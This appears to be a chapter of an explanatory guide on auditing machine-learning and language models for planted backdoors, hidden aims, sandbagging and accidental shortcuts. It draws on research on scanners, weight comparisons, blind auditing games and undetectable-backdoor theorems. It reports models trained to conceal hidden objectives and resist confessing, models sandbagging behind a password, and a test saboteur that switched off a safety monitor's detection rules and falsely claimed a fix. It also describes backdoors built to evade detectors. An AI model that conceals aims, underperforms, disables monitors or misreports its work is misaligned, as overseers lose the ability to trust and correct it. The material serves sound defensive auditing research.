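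The other result is harder to explain. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each of several backdoored models, one of which had the same trigger and hidden reply as Microsoft's main test. They ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared there than in the original model's continuations. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. They tried only the scanner's first step, with a simpler ranking, so this is not a failed replication of the whole scanner. But it suggests whether the trigger leaks depends a good deal on the model or on how an auditor prompts it.

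Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many companies start from a public model, called the base, and fine-tune it for their own purpose. If the lender's supplier did this, the auditor can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Those changes include what the model learned for its ordinary task as well as anything planted, and two recent preprints describe attempts to separate them.

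Khilar's method looks for the trigger. It assumes that a model that has learned to react to one particular token must have changed the weights that first process that token:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect, in the early layers.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this change acts on the base model's internal representation of the token.
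3. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and use the results to standardise each token's score.
4. Report the token with the highest score, leaving out punctuation and short fragments.

```
score = (strength in suspect - average strength in clean pairs)
        / standard deviation in clean pairs
```

The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is being trained to do. Before standardising, the measurements from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

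In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever the user suggested, including that Quito is the capital of Peru. The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, which helps if she doesn't trust it.

The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts. These models had only six different trigger phrases among them, each had fewer than 500 million parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task. An early version of the method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a different speed. A correction removed both false alarms.

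Khilar then tested the method against two kinds of attacker who knew how it worked. Both defeated it every time, one on 16 models and the other on eight, and both could keep the backdoor working fully. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

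Petrowitsch and colleagues mostly look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and compared it with its base in three ways:

- **Outputs.** They gave both models 1,000 ordinary texts and listed the words that fine-tuning had most often made more likely.
- **Activations.** They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the start of 10,000 ordinary texts and translated it into words.
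- **Weights.** They found the main directions in which the changed weights push the model's internal state and translated those into words, with a refined version of the Jacobian lens.

One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret string. In tests without the string, the model never mentioned whales, but "whale" still came first in the list made by comparing outputs. Fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere, and this increase was measurable though too small to show in the answers.

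The best method, a comparison of weights, put a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But each approach failed against a backdoor designed to avoid it. These are the best ranks of any whale word among 72,558 words:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Comparing outputs | Comparing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Designed to avoid comparisons of outputs and activations | 8,582 | 1 |
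| Two versions designed to avoid comparisons of weights | 1 and 1 | 101 and 261 |

An auditor should therefore use both. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not report a backdoor that combined the two kinds of evasion, but an attacker would have good reason to try combining them.

They also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts but only normal answers. In one of the 11 successes, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the same words appeared just as high in the control's list. The comparison had detected a change that fine-tuning made to how both models refuse requests, not the trigger's ability to switch refusals off. A separate method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked it high in the controls, so the auditor would have to test whether each candidate actually changes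 the model's behaviour.

The test conditions also made detection easier. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, but a real attacker might use a far smaller share. The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor who saw "whale" at the top of a list would have to work out whether it reflected a planted behaviour or a harmless effect of fine-tuning, since a model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably produce the same list.

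Both preprints assume that the base model is clean. If the base already had the backdoor, both models contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the evidence.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models from a public website, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner detects 88 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones:

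```
backdoored models flagged         100 * 0.88  =     88
clean models flagged           99,900 * 0.05  =  4,995
share of alarms that are real     88 / 5,083  =   1.7%
```

As with the tools that search executables, most alarms are false because backdoors are so rare. Here only about 2 percent are real.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show that its true rate is much lower than 5 percent. A scanner with a 5 percent rate would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about half the time, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51. The same calculation as for a run of clean tests gives an upper limit of about 21 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and that limit applies only to models like the 13 tested.

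The share of real alarms depends heavily on where in that range the true rate is:

| False-positive rate | Clean models flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The sample should include fine-tuned models with harmless fixed responses, such as a customer-service model that always gives the same reply when somebody mentions a refund. A scanner that looks for repeated answers could easily flag that reply as a backdoor.

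False alarms are easier to rule out when the scanner supplies a candidate trigger. The auditor can add the candidate to a few hundred ordinary prompts and check whether the model does anything harmful, and a computer can do most of this work. A weight classifier would leave her with 5,083 suspicious models and no trigger to test. A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms from 4,995 to about 250 and raise the share of alarms that are real to 24 percent, but only if the two scanners' errors were independent. Two scanners that both react to repeated answers would tend to flag the same harmless models.

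An alarm is also more likely to be correct if the auditor already has reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose the lender has caught an employee of its supplier taking bribes, and puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten. With the same scanner, an alarm would raise that chance to 66 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 1.4 percent.

The clean result is less reassuring than the arithmetic suggests, because the 88 percent comes from a backdoor whose makers were not trying to hide it from the scanner. Someone who planted a backdoor for money could test it against any published scanner before delivering the model. If the scanner had almost no chance of detecting that backdoor, a clean result would leave the lender's estimate of the chance of a backdoor at about one in ten.

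## Auditing language models for hidden aims and accidental faults

A scanner that looks for triggers can miss a fault that affects every answer a little. Suppose the supplier of the lender's language model earns a fee for each approved loan. It has trained the model to choose the higher figure whenever an applicant's letter is vague about income, and to deny this if asked. The model has an aim that the lender doesn't know about, and no secret phrase triggers it. A model could also overstate incomes by accident, for example if the people who rated its answers during training preferred a confident figure to "unclear". In both cases, the auditor has to find a tendency without knowing what it is.

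### A blind auditing game

Auditors' skill at finding hidden aims is hard to measure because nobody knows what hidden aims ordinary models have. Researchers therefore use blind auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The game concerned reward models, which developers use during training to predict how highly people would rate an answer. These predictions are sometimes wrong, so a language model can earn a high score with an answer that people wouldn't want. The researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores even with such answers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that they invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for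 chocolate in any recipe, and taught Claude about them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training, which they repeated in a modified form on an open-weight model:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described the biases.
2. They trained it to exploit most of the biases in its answers. They held back five, to test whether it would also exploit biases that it had only read about.
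3. They trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal what it was doing.

The copy exploited the five biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the original model. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such audits. But in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda recalled that a team with sparse autoencoders had one member in New York, who finished the audit before teammates on the Pacific coast had started work. Those teammates formed a separate team, which did less well.

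Sparse autoencoders helped because some features became active when the model was exploiting a bias, even in harmless conversations. The samples of training data also helped, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the teams' success largely to them. Because the three successful teams had both the data and the weights, their results alone can't show how much each contributed.

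Another method, which needed neither, was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned not to reveal the biases when it answered as the assistant. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2 percent of these messages revealed something about the biases. At that rate, an auditor needs about 250 samples for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one revealing message. Asking the model to complete a passage about "the assistant" revealed something in 11.4 percent of attempts, which reduces the number of samples needed to about 25.

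Both methods almost always failed on the copy. Its makers had trained it more effectively against confessing, and the training carried over to these unusual prompts. A sparse autoencoder still had a feature that became active when the copy exploited a bias, but that feature also responded to chemistry terms. Nobody ran a blind game with the copy, so an auditor might not have recognised what the feature meant.

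### Automated auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an automated auditor can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could question a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13 percent of attempts, and it tended to stick to its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

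*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of one open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers but not of other people. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing. The milder kind showed the model good evasive answers, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions. Before this training, the models confessed on about 9 percent of prompts if trained on conversations and 51 percent if trained on documents. The stricter training reduced both figures to 2 percent or less.

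An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
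| A helper that has the model write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue plain text, it never did.

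Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. Adjusting activations towards honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Petri's standard tests mostly concern sabotage, so an agent that read the results tended to look for sabotage and asked fewer questions of its own. But Petri did help the agent catch models that gave in to users who were wrong, a behaviour that often took several messages to appear. The agent found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without.

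The type of model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its auditing tools only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well they work.

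These success rates also don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. The agent gets ten guesses per run, and a run can count as a success even if nine of them are wrong. Stronger agents would probably find more planted behaviours, but somebody would still have to check their guesses.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. In one test, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's detection rules and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, which a researcher used to identify all five models correctly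 within two hours.

Working alone, the agent caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but all five models misbehaved in small ways, so the averages and the summary obscured the clearest examples. The researcher found those examples by reading the worst-scoring conversations. The lender's auditor should likewise read the worst-scoring letters, since an average over thousands of letters could easily hide a few invented incomes.

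### A game the auditors lost

A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors two models that did this and three harmless ones. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The harmless ones had odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, which the team that prepared the models had added to mislead the auditors.

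After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and using probes, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. According to the LessWrong version of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they were more than 90 percent sure that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, but gave only a 25 percent chance that one of the actual sandbaggers was. Their report called that model "the only model that should be deployed". A lender that followed this advice would have installed a faulty model and rejected three sound ones.

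The model they cleared had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. Probes on the activations worked better than reading answers and correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but the double negatives also triggered them.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one they had missed. But some harmless models improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

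### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training for one purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. An aim that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Marks and colleagues trained their model's biases into it using invented documents, which AuditBench suggests makes a model easier to audit.

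Natural behaviours may also be easier to detect than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided to underperform on its own might leave written reasoning that an auditor could read. So nobody can convert a success rate on planted behaviours into a rate for natural ones, or even be sure which would be higher.

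Auditors sometimes find behaviour that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other for long enough, very often began to express spiritual bliss. This finding doesn't show how many other unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Many accidental faults come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicted the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to that answer. The training procedure cannot distinguish such a cue from a relevant one.

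In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A network could also identify almost perfectly which institution an image came from, partly because technicians place metal markers on the edge of an X-ray and each institution had its own style of marker.

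Ranking the images by institution alone would have scored 0.86 on the accuracy measure that Caruana's team used for its pneumonia models. The network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. It had learned something about pneumonia, but the score of 0.93 made it look better than it was.

Language models take shortcuts too. Chantal Shaib and colleagues found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) that models associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics. A model that has seen many questions like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same grammatical pattern.

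Training can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The model had accidentally learned something like the aim that Marks and colleagues planted. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. The company's usual tests had shown good results, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

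### How auditors look for shortcuts

The simplest method is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. For the X-rays, an auditor could cover the metal marker. For the lender's model, she could take a few hundred letters and change the font, the order of the paragraphs or the employer's name, while leaving the stated income alone. If the extracted income changes, she has found a fault and has examples to show the lender. But she has to think of the right detail first, which is hard when the cue is as odd as a grammatical pattern.

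She can also compare error rates between groups, because a shortcut that works for most people may fail for a minority. Suppose she checks 10,000 extracted incomes against bank statements:

| Applicants | Number | Wrong incomes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,500 | 285 | 3% |
| Self-employed | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| All | 10,000 | 405 | 4% |

The overall error rate looks acceptable, but the model gets nearly a quarter of the self-employed applicants wrong. If she checked only 1,000 letters, about 50 would come from self-employed people, and that group's true error rate could plausibly be from 12 to 36 percent. So she should choose extra letters from small groups instead of sampling everyone at the same rate.

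This method requires the auditor to know the right answers. She can look up an applicant's income, but she can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The lender's records may therefore show which approvals were mistakes but not which refusals were.

Finally, she can test the model on data from a place or period not used in its training, as Zech's team did with the Indiana images. The lender could use letters from a region where it has only just begun to lend. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that the model depended on something about the old data, but not what that was. Good results are reassuring only if the new data lack the misleading cue. If both regions use the same application form, for example, the test can't reveal a shortcut based on its layout.

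### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, partly because gradients let them search systematically for inputs that make a model fail. They add that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts don't. In the sandbagging game, for example, the auditors missed one model until they could train it. The team with only black-box access to Marks and colleagues' model failed to find its hidden aim.

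AuditBench seems to suggest the opposite, because its best tools were black-box. White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models but slightly reduced it on the models trained more strictly not to confess. In tests on a model that criticised AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 15 with each of two black-box helpers. But the agent often failed to understand the white-box tools' output, and a skilled person might have done better. The black-box tools also let the agent write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, and a lender that rents a model through an ordinary chat service may be unable to do either.

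Extra access helps less when auditors have no idea what to look for. In the auditing games in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a team of auditors had to tell a harmful model from a harmless version of it. With image networks, they succeeded every time by searching for inputs that made the networks fail, using hints from the other team. With language models, neither black-box nor white-box methods worked well until the auditors had a hint about the kind of input involved. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that may avoid the need for such hints. In controlled tests, slight further training on a small, fixed set of examples revealed hidden behaviours, even though the examples didn't closely match those behaviours. Researchers have yet to compare the method with others.

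*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests have the advantage of working on any kind of model. But language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, so good answers in an audit are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

Developers restrict access for understandable reasons. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and the training data may contain trade secrets or personal information. Black-box access avoids some of these risks. The AI Security Institute, the British government body whose researchers led the sandbagging game, notes that outside testers are not always allowed to train a model, although training was the most effective method in that game.

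Casper and colleagues answer that developers can give auditors more access without handing over the weights. An auditor could run her tools through a restricted connection to the developer's computers or work in a secure room on its premises, under a contract that penalises leaks. These precautions deal with theft, but they give a supplier no reason to help an auditor find faults in its product. The lender should therefore ask for this access before it signs with a supplier, while it can still choose another.

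## What can and cannot be proved about a trained model

A proof can cover every input, while tests, scanners and blind audits all leave some unexamined. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, and auditors can already prove useful facts about some small networks. But cryptographers have proved that certain other models could contain a planted backdoor that no practical test would find.

### Bounding a network's output

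A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range. Suppose the lender wants its network to refuse everybody with a recent default whose income is at most five times the repayment. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network have a single hidden unit. For people with a recent default, it computes

```
unit  = max(0, 2 * (income / repayment) - (other loans) - 9)
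score = unit - 2
approve if score >= 0
```

Applicants have between zero and three other loans. A higher income raises the unit's value and other loans lower it, so the highest possible value is 2 × 5 − 0 − 9 = 1. The lowest result is 2 × 0 − 3 − 9 = −12, which the unit replaces with 0. The unit is therefore always between 0 and 1, and the score is between −2 and −1. These two calculations show that the network refuses every such applicant, for every possible income in the range.

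In a larger network, the verifier passes ranges like these from layer to layer, but they tend to become wider than they should. Suppose another network uses two units that both depend on r, the ratio of income to repayment, and that r is between 2 and 4:

```
A = max(0, r - 2)      between 0 and 2
B = max(0, r - 3)      between 0 and 1
score = A - B          between -1 and 2, judging by these ranges alone
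```

A score of −1 would require A to be 0 and B to be 1. This can't happen, because A is 0 only when r is 2 and B is 1 only when r is 4. Splitting the range at 3 gives bounds that rule it out. Below 3, B is 0 and A is at least 0. Above 3, A is at least 1 and B is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0 in both halves, so the network approves everyone in the range.

Each split can double the number of cases, so if 300 units could each be on or off within the range, there might be 2³⁰⁰ cases to check. Good verifiers avoid most of them by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives narrower ranges and leaves fewer units to split.

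### From aircraft to image networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its original decision table took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

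In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove that most of these networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within specified limits. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave advice that violated a different requirement. Both results depended on requirements that could be written as numbers.

Neural network verifiers now compete every year. Eleven teams took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines splitting with fast calculation of ranges on graphics processors.

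The 2026 benchmarks still included ACAS Xu, along with one based on VGG-16, an image network design with about 138 million parameters. Teams attempt to verify networks of that size, but the benchmark's inclusion doesn't show how much they can prove. A typical task is only to determine whether small changes to one picture can alter the answer. The language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is almost 3,000 times as large as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

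Even a completed proof needs checking. The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to check it. A false proof can escape notice if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit may therefore work on one system and fail on another. The lender's auditor could allow for this by requiring a safety margin, such as a score below −0.01 instead of below 0.

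### Why robustness does not rule out a backdoor

A network is robust around an input if small changes to that input can't alter its decision. Suppose a verifier proves that the lender's document network still recognises a particular payslip when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1 percent. The proof applies only to that payslip, and it doesn't rule out a trigger such as a small black mark, which changes a few pixels by far more than 1 percent.

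A model can be robust and still be wrong. Someone who wants the model to approve a particular applicant could make it approve every application that closely resembles hers. A verifier would then correctly report that small changes to her application do not affect the decision.

To rule out a backdoor, the auditor has to prove that the network meets, for every possible input, a requirement that the backdoor would break. If she proves that the network never approves a loan for anybody with a recent default, no trigger can get such a person a loan. Such a proof may well be feasible for a network with 20 inputs and 50 hidden units. But it would not rule out a backdoor that made the network refuse certain honest applicants.

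Such a requirement is much harder to write for the language model that reads applicants' letters. The lender wants the model to report the income each letter states, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what an arbitrary letter states.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train its loan model. The company sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each one which minor details to change so that the model approves the loan. The model does well on the bank's accuracy tests because ordinary applications almost never contain the right changes.

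"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody who can only submit inputs and see outputs can tell the backdoored model from the original in a reasonable time. It is white-box undetectable if nobody can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one in a reasonable time, even with its full description, including all its weights. A reasonable time is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube.

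The theorem has a black-box part and a white-box part, and the white-box part covers far fewer models:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Models trained with random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whose units replace negative results with zero | Finding certain faint patterns in random data is hard |

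A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a many-dimensional grid and are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Random Fourier features are a method that sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The assumption in the last row concerns two related problems, sparse PCA and planted clique. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but most cryptographers believe them.

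The backdoors are undetectable because finding the trigger would amount to breaking a cryptographic scheme.

The black-box result matters most to a lender that rents a model and receives only scores. The lender cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a competent and dishonest vendor, however many applications it submits. An auditor with the weights might notice the added components, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not design this backdoor to be hidden from someone who can inspect the model. She still could not produce an input that triggers it. Fuzzers likewise cannot produce the signed input that triggers the XZ Utils backdoor.

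The white-box result is more surprising but covers much simpler models than those in common use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the version based on lattice problems, an outsider without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as effectively as someone with the key can. The backdoor's owner therefore gains no real advantage from it, even though it is undetectable.

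The theorem also limits fast verifiers. If a fast verifier could certify honestly trained models of these kinds as robust and never certified a backdoored one, it could tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast verifier that never wrongly certifies a model must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest models too. This limit does not apply to slow verifiers or to proofs about networks small enough to search exhaustively.

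### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The 2022 theorem concerns an auditor who has to judge a model before anyone uses the trigger. A monitor that checks each application as it arrives has an easier task, because the trigger may be in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

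1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest model on only a tiny share of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

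A class of models is defendable if the defender can win almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the defence. Under this definition, the attacker cannot choose the trigger, because otherwise defence would be impossible.

The general defence is to retrain. The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then checks the new model's answer to the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, she raises an alarm. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000. A sample of 20,000 inputs then has only about an 18 percent chance of including a changed answer, so most of the new models are trained without any. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch by retraining, although they are harder to find by random testing.

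The sample must also be large enough to learn from, and the size needed depends on the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because the cutoff can be set to approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if the share of changed answers is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

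With realistic computing power, the answer depends on the type of model:

| Class of model | Can a fast defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that a fast procedure can learn from examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of moderate size, if all inputs are equally likely | Yes, by a very quick check |
| All logical circuits of moderate size | No, under two cryptographic assumptions |

The check for decision trees needs no retraining. An exception for one rare input requires a long chain of questions, so the defender counts how many questions led to the answer. In a tree with 32 leaves whose questions each split the remaining inputs in half, a random input has at most a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a leaf 15 or more questions deep, so the case of an applicant who ends up there is worth reviewing.

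The negative result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programmers can scramble either of two programs with identical behaviour so thoroughly that nobody can tell which one they started from. Circuits of moderate size can compute anything that a neural network of moderate size can, so no fast defence can work for every possible network. A fast defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction, although it might produce models that are obscure in a looser sense.

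They also acknowledge that the random trigger limits what the game can represent. They are mainly interested in models that might learn to behave well only when they seem to be in training. Such a model's triggers would not be chosen at random, and retraining might teach the same behaviour again.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the main reply to the 2022 theorem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Shafi Goldwasser was also one of the cryptographers behind the 2022 theorem.

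For example, suppose a model sets credit limits, and the correct limit is always 0.3 times monthly income. An applicant with an income of 2,000 has paid for a backdoor that gives him a limit of 5,000. Instead of asking the model about him, the lender asks about two random incomes and extends the line through the answers:

```
income 3,000    model's answer    900
income 4,000    model's answer  1,200
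income 2,000    from the line     600
```

The lender repeats this with other random incomes and takes the median. The applicant controls what his own application says but not the random incomes, and a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect those.

An older defence adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This works if the lender knows how small the attacker's changes must be. But an attacker can corrupt every answer near one application, so Goldwasser and colleagues use inputs spread over the whole range instead.

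The guarantee has three conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the lender can check with a modest sample. Inputs must be spread evenly over the range of possible values. And the correct answers must be close to a simple kind of function, such as a straight line, a polynomial, or a shallow decision tree with yes-or-no inputs. The lender mostly has to assume that this last condition holds.

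Errors also grow when the lender extends a line. In the basic method for straight-line rules with n inputs, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the lender will accept in the final answer, or 400 times smaller with 20 inputs. A more elaborate method lowers this factor if the errors in the true data are harmless random noise. For polynomials, the factor can be far higher.

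Because of these conditions, the method offers the lender little. Real applicants are not spread evenly over all possible incomes and debts. If a straight line described repayment well, the lender could fit one to its 50,000 past loans and read the result. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when the correct answers have no pattern, removing a backdoor takes at least as much work as training a new model. The method has a clearer advantage for some more complicated yes-or-no rules. Researchers believe these rules are slow to learn from examples, but a user can recover them quickly by querying an existing model. The method needs only black-box access, so it would also work on a rented model.

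### Ordinary attackers and language models

The undetectability theorem describes the best that a skilled attacker who controls the training could do. Many attackers are weaker because they can only slip false examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these attackers cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn, because if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender can run the same training on similar examples and learn to recognise it too.

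In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that contain the trigger. A lender that had caught a fraud ring might have some such inputs, but one that was only considering a purchase would have none. Kaneko distinguishes working out a trigger's rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and the argument covers only the first. It also excludes attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, both of which a dishonest supplier could do.

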